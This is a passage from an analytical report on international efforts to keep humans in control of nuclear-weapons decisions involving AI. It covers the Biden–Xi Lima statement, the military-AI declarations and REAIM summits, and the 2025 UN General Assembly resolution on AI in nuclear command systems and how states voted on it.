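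China's first account kept the nuclear sentence while leaving out the general language on AI risk, so Beijing was not trying to hide what it had agreed about nuclear weapons. The Lowy Institute noted that the sentence came at the very end of the account's main text and thought this might reflect Beijing's reluctance. The placement is weak evidence and matters less than the omission, because the whole AI passage comes last among the subjects on which the presidents agreed, and in the second account the sentence about military AI follows the nuclear one.

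### What the sentence covers

The sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not mention the sensors that detect a launch, the analysts or programs that judge whether an attack is real, the planners who prepare the options, or the crews who receive and carry out the order. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* also distinguishes the decision to use nuclear weapons from the integration of AI into nuclear command, control and communications. According to the Jamestown Foundation, deciding how to use AI in those systems is far more complicated than deciding to keep a human in the loop.

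The presidents also did not specify which human must have control, so a head of state could delegate the authority to a general without departing from the text. It would be harder to judge a case in which a leader had approved a standing instruction for a computer to launch if the capital were destroyed. The leader would have made a decision, but months or years before the launch and without knowing the circumstances. Whether that counts as control over "the decision" depends on whether the decision is the instruction or the later launch.

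The word "control" is also open to interpretation. It could mean only that a person decides, or it could require that the person understand the situation well enough to decide differently. Affirming a "need" is also weaker than promising to act, as Britain did in June 2022 when it wrote that it "will ensure" political control of its weapons.

Later descriptions have made the statement sound stronger. In a February 2026 interview, Sullivan described it as an agreement that both countries would, "as a matter of policy", never hand the decision to an AI (Amanpour and Company's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026)). *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* describes an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether. The surrounding passage in the statement shows that AI was the concern, but the nuclear sentence, like the three-power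 clause of 2022, does not mention AI, so it also applies to older software.

### A false alarm as a test

Suppose an AI system in a warning centre combines satellite and radar data and wrongly reports that missiles are on their way. Officers pass the report to the president, who has a few minutes to decide and orders a nuclear response. Crews carry out the order, and nobody discovers until afterwards that there was no attack.

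On the plain reading, both governments could say that the statement had been respected, because a human made the decision. The error was in the information behind that decision, which the sentence does not mention. On a more demanding reading, the president was not in control, because a machine had supplied a false picture and left no time to question it. If officers had checked the report against a separate sensor and the president had known how uncertain it was, the statement might have been respected even on this reading, although the same people would have died.

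The plain reading fits the negotiating history better. Since 2022 the United States had been using a broader formula that covered actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision. The same words appeared in the Seoul text, which China declined to endorse two months before Lima. American negotiators therefore already had wording that covered warning and assessment, but the text the presidents agreed on did not include it.

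If a Chinese leader in this example responded to a false alarm with a nuclear strike, China would break its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, even though the leader believed the strike was retaliation. The strike would still be consistent with a plain reading of the Lima statement.

### A first step or an empty one

Sullivan defended the statement by saying "you need to start somewhere". He told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, but he worried that two major nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He has since said that "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit" with the Chinese government on security, and that negotiating even one simple sentence took about a year. A government that has agreed to discuss the subject once may find it easier to do so again.

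Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) also considers the statement helpful, because it reduced concern that major nuclear powers might automate launch decisions. That is a benefit if planners in either country would otherwise have prepared for an automated rival. However, a planner who already suspected the other side of secretly automating its forces would have little reason to be reassured, since neither government offered any way to check.

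One argument against the statement's importance is that Sullivan himself acknowledged the risk was not imminent. The United States had already accepted the principle in broader terms, and it is hard to name a Chinese programme that the sentence would have stopped. Neither country had to dismantle a system, change a procedure or answer a question. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the mutual declaration "did not amount to a formal agreement". Biden also could not commit his successor. When asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would implement the agreement, Sullivan replied, "No, obviously not", and added that the incoming administration would make its own decisions.

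Both arguments can be right, because they concern different kinds of concession. The two sides gave up almost nothing militarily, which is probably why both could accept the statement. But China did make a diplomatic concession by moving away from Russia's position and accepting an American idea that it had resisted for a year. Such a concession is mainly useful as a basis for later agreements, so much of the statement's value depends on what followed.

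### What has happened since

China returned to the subject in November 2025 in a government white paper on arms control. According to the Arms Control Association, China wrote that people must bear "the ultimate responsibility" and that humans must control all the weapons concerned, to prevent "unauthorized actions". The passage covers more kinds of weapon than the Lima sentence, but it does not single out nuclear weapons or the decision to use them. Preventing weapons from acting without authority is also a different problem from preventing a president from giving a valid order because of a false warning.

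The white paper also reaffirmed the no-first-use pledge, but Asia Times points out that China's nuclear arsenal was expanding rapidly at the time. That autumn, China abstained from the General Assembly vote on a resolution about AI in nuclear command systems, despite its support for the principle in Lima.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 and announced outcomes that were mostly about trade. Official contact on AI safety had stopped by then, and a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review describes a two-year halt. Sullivan says that during the transition he urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue, but they "didn't seem particularly interested". Interest revived in spring 2026 after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials in both countries.

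The renewed contacts have focused on other dangers. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a planned "protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit*. Trump said he had also raised "denuclearization" and received "a very positive response", but Wang Yi did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement on the visit, Davenport reports. Before the summit, Chatham House had suggested that either government share its analysis of specific military AI systems and let the other correct its assumptions. Such an exchange could have covered warning and planning software without a new treaty.

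Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced firmer arrangements. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two countries established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House used nearly the same words but replaced "AI" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Neither government repeated the Lima sentence in these announcements.

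The incident channel could in principle help with a false alarm, for example by letting one side warn the other that a system had malfunctioned. But the announcements do not define an incident or specify whether the term covers military systems. The two armed forces separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", and that agreement may be more relevant to a nuclear crisis.

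No technical talks on human control of nuclear weapons are known to have followed the Lima statement. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association found none under way among the major nuclear-armed states. U.S. and Chinese officials could now raise the subject in their AI dialogue, which the two governments have described only as an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits.

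## The nuclear clause in the declarations on responsible military AI

While pressing China for a joint statement, American officials were also trying to spread the three-power clause of 2022 among states without nuclear weapons. On 16 February 2023 the State Department published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which listed twelve practices for other governments to endorse. One was the nuclear clause, under which states "should maintain human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, calls this the declaration's one significant innovation, since the rest largely repeated Pentagon and NATO principles.

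In 2022 the three governments wrote that "we will maintain" control, a promise about their own forces. The declaration turned this promise into a recommendation to all states, most of which have no nuclear weapons. Under the clause, AI could still inform a decision about nuclear use, provided that people kept control of the critical steps. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* overstates the provision by describing it as a call to keep AI from "any involvement" in nuclear use.

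### The version of November 2023

The clause is missing from the final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, the version that other governments endorsed. Launched in November 2023, the final declaration has ten measures and does not contain the word "nuclear". Only the United States had publicly endorsed the February version, which included the clause.

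Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, attribute the removal to American consultations with allies, which suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". They cite remarks at the launch by Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, gives a more specific reason: many signatories did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. A government that wants these weapons abolished can see a rule about how to decide on their use as acceptance that someone may use them.

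The two explanations are compatible, but the official one is much vaguer. Steene and Jenks (2023) comment on the new version paragraph by paragraph in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, but they do not mention the missing clause, even though Steene, a Pentagon adviser, had helped develop the declaration.

Depp expected the omission to make little difference to American policy, because the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review already contained the commitment. The omission had more effect on what the other endorsers accepted about software. According to Steene and Jenks, the "military AI capabilities" in the declaration include decision support systems and programs that combine intelligence and surveillance data. The ten measures therefore still apply to much of the software that could inform a nuclear decision. Under these measures, governments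 should test the software within well-defined uses, have senior officials oversee it if the consequences are high, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. They should also train users to resist automation bias, which the February version had not mentioned.

However, none of the ten measures requires a person to control any particular step. A thoroughly tested warning program that ran without human operators could comply with most of them and still violate the deleted clause.

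### What an endorsing government takes on

The declaration adds no obligations under international law. Endorsing states say they "will" implement the measures, make their commitment public, release "appropriate information" on implementation and continue talking to one another. Steene and Jenks stress that endorsement involves practical work inside defence ministries as well as a political signature.

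Outsiders would find it hard to check that work. Each government decides what information is appropriate to release, and the transparency measure requires only that a state's own defence personnel can audit its systems. The declaration sets no deadline and creates no body to review progress. A government that ignored it would risk little more than criticism from the other endorsers.

Endorsement led to a plenary meeting in March 2024, where the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries, and the endorsing states planned three working groups under Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The number of endorsers rose from 31 at the launch to 58 a year later. China and Russia had not joined by May 2024, according to Fox News' *State Department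 wants China, Russia to declare AI won't control nuclear weapons*. The growth in endorsements came after the nuclear clause had been removed, so it cannot be counted as support for the clause.

### The Hague and Seoul

The clause reappeared through REAIM, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain for governments, companies and researchers. The Netherlands and South Korea began the series in The Hague in February 2023. Fifty-seven governments endorsed the first summit's Call to Action, including the United States, China, France and the United Kingdom. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not. The organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*.

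The Call to Action contained no commitment on nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues identify three state-led initiatives that directly address AI in nuclear forces, and the Call to Action is not among them. It invited states to develop national strategies and to keep talking. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, judges that it attracted support but added no substantial new measures. China's endorsement therefore did not commit Beijing to anything on nuclear decisions.

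Nearly 100 countries took part in the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, and just over 60 endorsed its Blueprint for Action. The text, reproduced in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, calls it "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" for every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". It then adds "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", a phrase that was not in the 2023 draft. This qualification addresses the objection Depp describes and may explain why so many non-nuclear states accepted the clause less than a year after others had resisted it.

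The paragraph before the clause lists "decision-support systems for combat operations" among the uses of AI that deserve particular attention. In the Blueprint, the governments thus recognise that software can be dangerous without releasing a weapon. They separately "stress" that human control over the steps that inform a nuclear decision is crucial, but they do not promise to do anything, and AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) points out that there is no penalty for a violation.

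AFP and GZERO Media both shortened the clause in their reports to "all actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment". This omitted "informing" and "critical", the two words that determine how much software the clause covers.

Four of the endorsers have nuclear weapons: France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Pakistan was the only nuclear-armed state that the summit added, since the other three had written the clause. The remaining endorsers make no nuclear use decisions, so their support can only express what they expect of states that do. China attended but did not endorse the Blueprint, and the organisers again did not invite Russia.

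### A Coruña

The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, five months later than planned. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its outcome document, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 endorsing states, including France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom. The United States and China declined to endorse it, and CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* names Russia and Israel among the other states that refused.

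*Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026) does not mention nuclear weapons. Its most relevant passage says that decision support systems using AI "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". This applies to military decisions in general, so on a plain reading it covers nuclear warning and planning. But the document lets the degree of human involvement depend on the context, the function, the risks and benefits, and human factors such as training and fatigue. A government could argue that the few minutes available during a missile attack justified less involvement, an argument that would be harder to reconcile with the Seoul clause.

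The endorsers also say they are building on the Call to Action and the Blueprint and want to put the principles in both into practice. France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom have therefore not abandoned the nuclear clause by endorsing a document without it. The document does not explain the omission. The drafters may have wanted to concentrate on practical steps for all armed forces, or to attract more support with a less contentious text, although support did not increase.

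Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, attribute the drop in endorsements largely to the Trump administration's disruption of American alliances. Governments unsure of their relations with Washington hesitate to sign principles it might oppose. According to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026), the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear that a less scrupulous enemy would exploit those limits. China continued to support human control in its own terms. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reproduces a Chinese position that weapon systems should always remain under human control and that the United Nations should help set the rules.

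### How firm the norm is

| Text | Nuclear clause | Endorsers | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, February 2023 | States "should maintain" control | None announced | Author | No | No |
| The Hague, February 2023 | None | 57 | Yes | Yes | Not invited |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | None | 58 by November 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| Seoul, September 2024 | "Especially crucial to maintain" control | Over 60 | Yes | No | Not invited |
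| A Coruña, February 2026 | None | 35, later 45 | No | No | No |

The presence or absence of the nuclear clause does not explain which countries signed each declaration. China endorsed the 2023 Hague text, which lacked the clause, but did not endorse the Seoul text, which included it, or the A Coruña text, which did not. (Dawn reported that China had also stayed out of the Hague text, which conflicts with the account in the American Journal of International Law.) The United States supported the clause at Seoul but later declined to endorse the A Coruña text. Each government's decision probably reflected its attitude to the summits, and to the other countries behind them, as much as its nuclear policy.

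National policy has been steadier. In Lima, Xi agreed to a sentence on human control two months after China declined the Seoul text, and the United States repeated the words "informing and executing" in its national report three months after A Coruña. Most recorded objections to a shared text concern whether it would legitimise nuclear weapons or who should write it. No government involved is reported to have argued that a machine should make the decision to use nuclear weapons.

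The commitment on software that informs the decision is much weaker. Of these declarations, only the Seoul text got other governments to endorse it, and only four nuclear-armed states have accepted that text. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) notes that the NPT review conference dropped its own draft language on AI three months after A Coruña. Governments do not routinely repeat the clause, as they would if the norm were firm.

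### Shared expectations or a substitute for binding rules

Kahn defends non-binding declarations as confidence-building measures, arrangements that help rivals understand one another's intentions and so reduce the risk of accidental war. Her Cold War examples include the hotline between Washington and Moscow, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and the advance notice of major troop movements required by the 1975 Helsinki Final Act. Each dealt with a narrow problem, and together they made military behaviour easier to interpret. She expects AI declarations to build norms in the same cumulative way.

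The comparison makes the nuclear clause look stronger than it is, because rivals can observe an army announcing a manoeuvre in advance, while a government can endorse the clause without any visible change. Kahn also thought that a separate commitment by the nuclear powers "could be an easy win", because the United States, France and the United Kingdom already followed the principle. Reaching agreement with just China then took most of another year, and that agreement covered only the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

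Depp, who also supports the declaration, warns that talking only to governments that already agree is "simply writing down an existing norm". He would rather take the clause to the regular meetings of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states. Horowitz and Kahn think REAIM has a future even without the great powers, with middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain leading it. That could work for training and testing, since these countries have their own armed forces to reform. It is less promising for the nuclear clause, because most middle powers have no nuclear command system to apply it to.

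Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons think that non-binding declarations do harm. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of such groups, called the February 2023 declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and accused Washington of undermining work on a treaty. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) welcomed the declaration as a positive signal but found it an inadequate response to the risks. According to the American Journal of International Law note, campaigners are suspicious because a non-binding text implies that existing law is good enough, an argument the United States was making against a treaty.

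The objection is strongest for autonomous weapons, where a clear majority of states want binding rules and the others can offer a declaration instead. The nuclear clause could not displace treaty negotiations on AI in nuclear command, because there were none. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* considers international limits in that field unlikely because they would be so difficult to verify. Even the established kind of nuclear treaty is in trouble, since New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired without a replacement in the same month as the A Coruña summit.

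A soft clause could still do harm if governments came to regard the subject as settled. Su and colleagues find that efforts to govern AI in nuclear weapons have focused on keeping a human in the loop. The researchers want states to work out how much human control is necessary and to set clear limits on the extent and type of AI in nuclear systems, neither of which the declarations do.

Some also worry that summits outside the United Nations fragment the debate and weaken more inclusive talks, a concern the UN Secretary-General recorded in a 2025 report on military AI. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe developments that suggest otherwise. The Netherlands and South Korea, which had started REAIM, sponsored a General Assembly resolution in December 2025 that arranged three days of talks on military AI in Geneva, open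 to all UN members. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia among those against.

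## The 2025 General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command systems

On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution solely on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the Arms Control Association calls it the Assembly's first attempt to address these risks. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. Because the vote was recorded, it shows the positions even of Israel and North Korea, which have made no comparable pledge of their own.

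### Sponsors and drafting

Mexico led the work, beginning consultations in July 2025 and tabling a draft on 16 October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. All six belong to the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Ten more countries co-sponsored the draft, including Brazil, Chile, Indonesia and Ireland. In the First Committee, where all UN members debate disarmament before the Assembly takes its final votes, more delegations than ever were worried about AI in nuclear command, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4*.

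Most of the bargaining took place before October. The UN General Assembly's report on the committee stage refers to the draft by its original number, with no revision, so members probably adopted the text as Mexico had tabled it. Delegations' later statements give some idea of the earlier changes. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the text had lost much of its "ambitious and robust outlook" on disarmament and risk reduction, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), a machine-generated transcript. Switzerland praised Mexico for "better focusing and balancing the text" to broaden support, and Japan also welcomed the revisions. Mexico seems to have weakened the disarmament language to attract governments that rely on nuclear deterrence.

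Mexico also promised the committee that the resolution would cost nothing and create no new mechanism or process. This removed a common reason for opposing UN resolutions, but it also meant that nobody would be responsible for following up. Egypt and Zimbabwe both objected to the cautious phrase "possible risks" in the title because they considered the risks real.

### Control over the systems

In the first operative paragraph of resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demands that "human control and oversight is maintained over" nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The demand applies "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a phrase repeated in the next two paragraphs. This phrase serves the same purpose as the similar qualification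 in the Seoul text.

The resolution's demand is much wider than the one Biden and Xi accepted in Lima. Their statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nuclear command systems also include the sensors, data-merging programs and planning tools used before that decision, and the links that carry the order afterwards. On a plain reading, the demand therefore covers software that only informs a decision. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as quoted in CounterPunch's *Is Artificial Intelligence in Charge of Nuclear Weapons?*, describes the resolution as an attempt to extend existing commitments to "the whole architecture that underpins nuclear decision-making".

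The preamble supports this reading. Its sponsors were concerned that AI could cause "distortions in decision-making environments" and shorten the time to respond. They also listed ways a system might mislead its users: malfunction, intrusion by an attacker, biases in the training data, and "hallucinations", the false outputs that AI models sometimes present as fact. All of these can affect a leader who personally makes the final decision.

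In the earlier example of a president who orders a nuclear response to an AI system's false alarm, a government could claim that it respected the Lima statement because a human gave the order. Under the resolution, it would also have to show that people had controlled and overseen the warning system. It could not show this if the program had sent its assessment straight to the president and no officer could question or stop it. But if trained officers had supervised the program and still believed its report, the government would have met the resolution's demand even though the false alarm led to a launch.

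The resolution is broader than the three-power clause of 2022 because it makes no exception for actions that a government does not consider "critical". It is also looser, because it applies human control to systems rather than to individual actions. An official could argue that a commander who can reconfigure a warning program or switch it off controls the system, even if the program sorts thousands of signals unattended.

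The resolution does not define "control" or "oversight". Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text ignored what is specific about ensuring human control in the nuclear field. Some supporters described the demand in their own terms. Iran said that the resolution underscored the need for "meaningful human control", a phrase that is not in the text. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Australia spoke of control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", the narrower Lima formula. The vote therefore does not show that a majority supported the resolution's widest reading.

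### Published policies and "autonomously initiate"

In the second operative paragraph, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to adopt and publish policies stating that command systems that integrate AI must remain under human control and oversight and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Governments should also "operationalize" these policies, which implies written procedures, training and technical limits. The Assembly also asks them to inform "relevant forums" about what they have done, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". A government could therefore cite security to withhold almost any detail of its warning software.

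It is unclear which governments the paragraph addresses. In the NPT, "nuclear-weapon States" covers only five countries. India and North Korea also call themselves nuclear-weapon states, but many UN members refuse to recognize either as one. The first paragraph avoids this problem by referring to the systems without naming an addressee.

The clause containing the words "initiate decisions" could mean only that an AI system must not itself decide to fire. It could also be read more broadly, to bar the system from starting the process that leads to a decision, for instance by classifying a signal as an attack and summoning the president to an emergency conference before any officer has checked it. The narrow reading is more likely, since the preamble singles out the "decision to launch" as one of the most sensitive stages. On that reading, the clause adds little to the Lima statement and would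 not stop a program from ranking the options for a president who had already joined the conference. Any limit on that program would have to come from the requirement for control and oversight in the same paragraph.

The clause also applies only to systems that integrate AI, another term the resolution leaves undefined. RSIS, a Singaporean research school, uses the term for systems trained on large datasets rather than those that follow pre-programmed rules. If a state adopted that definition, a computer with fixed instructions to launch after an attack would fall outside the ban on initiating decisions. The first paragraph would still apply to it, because that paragraph covers all command systems.

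Several nuclear-armed states published statements on human control in the months after the vote, including Russia and the United States in their NPT reports and India at the Conference on Disarmament. The resolution may not have influenced these statements, since the NPT reports were due anyway and India had already stated its position when it explained its abstention. The statements also affirm the principle of human control without describing the procedures for applying it, so they meet the resolution's request to publish a policy better than its request to implement that policy.

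### What "demands" can achieve

"Demands" is among the strongest verbs the Assembly uses, but it creates no legal duty. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can only make recommendations to states on matters of peace and security. The Security Council can bind states, but its five veto-holding members are also the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. The Council could make the demand binding only if none of them vetoed it.

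Assembly resolutions can sometimes help create customary law, which arises when states consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that a series of Assembly resolutions condemning the weapons did not prove such a belief, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained. Resolution 80/23 has the same weakness because the states whose practice matters most all withheld their support.

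The Assembly does have authority over its own agenda. In the fourth operative paragraph, it decided to put the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session. This is the only part of the resolution that took effect without any government's cooperation.

In the third paragraph, which depends entirely on cooperation, the Assembly stresses an "urgent need" to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures in disarmament bodies, treaty meetings and regional forums. Common understandings could settle what "oversight" requires or which systems count as part of nuclear command. But the Assembly did not choose a forum or set a deadline, and Switzerland complained that the text was not concrete enough about how the work should proceed. The most obvious forum was the NPT review conference in spring 2026, but the passages on AI were dropped from the draft a day before the conference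 ended.

RSIS nevertheless considers the resolution a significant step, because it gives later negotiations a reference point and creates a regular forum for a subject that nuclear-armed states prefer not to discuss. The forum's value depends on those states taking part, and most of them voted against the resolution.

### The votes

On 31 October 2025, the First Committee voted on the whole text and, separately, on the preamble's paragraph about AI's technical flaws and the paragraph that put the subject on the next agenda. The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) gives each country's vote. The last column shows the plenary vote of 1 December. RSIS names the three nuclear-armed states that abstained in that vote.

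| State | Technical flaws | Next agenda | Whole text, committee | Whole text, plenary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| France | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Israel | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | Against | Against |
| Pakistan | In favour | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
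| Russia | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| United Kingdom | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| United States | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| All members (for–against–abstaining) | 94–8–47 | 101–7–43 | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 |

Argentina and Burundi were the other opponents in committee, and the Central African Republic joined them in plenary. The resolution had much less support than the one on autonomous weapons, which the Assembly passed by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

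The committee vote mainly divided states that depend on nuclear deterrence, their own or an ally's, from states that do not. No NATO member voted in favour. France, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed the text, and the other 29 members abstained. Japan and South Korea, which also rely on American nuclear protection, abstained too. Australia was the clearest exception, since it relies on American protection but voted in favour. RSIS describes the vote as a familiar divide between states with and without nuclear weapons, and *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank ORF, does much the same. However, 41 of the 44 abstentions came from countries without nuclear weapons.

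Belgium, Canada and Japan were among the allies that abstained on the resolution as a whole, but they voted to put the subject on the next agenda so that the debate could continue. Switzerland supported the whole resolution but abstained on the paragraph about technical flaws. It thought the paragraph confused general computer problems, such as intrusion, with weaknesses specific to AI, and might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

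### Why the nuclear-armed states withheld support

France spoke after the committee vote on behalf of itself, the United Kingdom and the United States. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) gives one objection, that the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and offers no examples. This limited objection is accurate. The preamble mentions AI's benefits only for disarmament, such as better verification and transparency. It omits those that armed forces expect in nuclear command, such as earlier detection of a launch or fewer false alarms.

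The text's omission of AI's benefits does not explain why the three voted no. Australia also wanted more about AI's opportunities, and Switzerland thought the text could have covered more fully how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, yet both voted in favour. Japan abstained, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities. The Arms Control Association connects the American vote with the Trump administration's broader hostility to international controls on AI. The American delegation had warned that another resolution on AI risked leading to "a global governance regime". That hostility would explain a vote against almost any text on the subject, but it does not apply to France or the United Kingdom, which have endorsed all three REAIM texts.

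Russia told the committee that separating AI in nuclear systems from the rest of strategic stability was counterproductive, and that states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in any such discussion. It also called the initiative premature because countries do not agree on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means. It argued that without agreed definitions, countries could interpret any commitment differently.

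Russia's point about definitions has some merit, since Iran and Australia described the same demand so differently. But it also supports the third operative paragraph, which calls for the common understandings that Russia says are missing. Russia disagrees more fundamentally about who should develop them. Countries without nuclear weapons would also suffer from a mistaken launch, and most of them are unwilling to leave the subject to the nine nuclear-armed governments. The lack of definitions did not stop Russia from publishing its own promise of "decisive human involvement" a few months later.

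Although India abstained, it accepted part of the argument. It acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises questions" and stated that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". But it called the subject very complex, said that some of the concepts lacked a common interpretation, and argued that AI might improve nuclear command and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. India used almost the same words at the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026. Because the two statements match, India's settled policy is more likely to be the official text of that speech, which covers only decisions on use, than the broader version attributed to the foreign secretary.

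RSIS only briefly summarises China's and Pakistan's reasoning. It describes China's as similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states, so China may have objected to the missing benefits, the choice of forum or both. Pakistan argued that the resolution left out risks beyond command systems and overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states manage those systems and what they disclose. But Pakistan's delegation had told the committee four days before the vote that AI-enabled weapons "heighten nuclear risks", especially without meaningful human control, and Pakistan was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the paragraph on technical flaws. Its reservations about disclosure suggest that it found the call to publish policies harder to accept than the principle of human control.

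Israel and North Korea used their statements on 30 October to explain their votes on other resolutions. North Korea's opposition is consistent with its 2022 law on automatic retaliation, but the law may not have been the reason for its vote.

### Voting against one's own policy

In the preamble, the Assembly takes note of the American and Chinese affirmation in Lima and urges "other similar explicit declarations". It also quotes the French and British policy of maintaining human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions. The United States, France and the United Kingdom nevertheless voted against the resolution, and China abstained. Australia had pointed out before the vote that the text supported these existing commitments. Egypt regretted afterwards that the nuclear-weapon states had chosen "to turn their back" despite Mexico's efforts to accommodate them.

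In their short reply, France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected to the lack of balance, then immediately repeated their "long-standing commitment" to human control in the words of 2022. In effect, they rejected the resolution but still supported the principle it contained, which is not a contradiction. The preamble attributes the clause about "informing and executing" only to France and the United Kingdom, but the joint statement confirmed that the Trump administration still accepted it, including the word "critical". The administration must therefore have dropped that word between the end of October 2025 and its national report of May 2026.

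The resolution also goes further than the policies it quotes. A government that supported it would have accepted human control over whole command systems, including steps it considers minor, and encouraged other countries to ask how the policy works in practice. A government that wanted to keep its promise unchanged therefore had a reason to vote no. The three did not give this reason, but RSIS suggests a similar one, that nuclear-weapon states opposed even a non-binding text because it might create expectations about their conduct.

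The separate vote on the agenda supports that explanation. Another session would have been a chance to correct any lack of balance, and Belgium, Canada and Japan voted for one. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against returning to the subject. Governments often oppose individual paragraphs of a resolution they intend to reject, so these three votes are not conclusive, but a wish to keep the subject out of the Assembly explains them better than a wish for different wording.

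### The agenda item for 2026

The fourth paragraph put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's 81st session, which began in September 2026. This allows any member to submit a new draft but does not require anyone to do so or to keep the old wording. Iran said in 2025 that it hoped to see its own proposals in "future iterations", and Australia encouraged Mexico to keep working with the nuclear-weapon states.

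The changes that delegations requested in 2025 would be difficult to combine. Adding text on AI's benefits in early warning might win over Japan and some NATO members, and it would remove the only objection that France, the United Kingdom and the United States stated. Egypt, which thought Mexico had already conceded too much, wanted to move in the opposite direction, with an urgent scientific discussion of AI across the entire life cycle of nuclear weapons, which would also address Pakistan's complaint that the resolution covered too few risks. Explaining what human control means in nuclear systems, as Switzerland requested, would make the demand for human control easier to apply, but it would also force supporters to choose between their different interpretations of it.

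Part of Russia's objection was that the text came before the whole Assembly, which redrafting could not change. The United States objected more generally to repeated votes. On 3 November 2025 it asked the sponsors of annual nuclear resolutions to introduce them only every two or three years, so that members would not have "the same contentious votes every year".

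## The Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons

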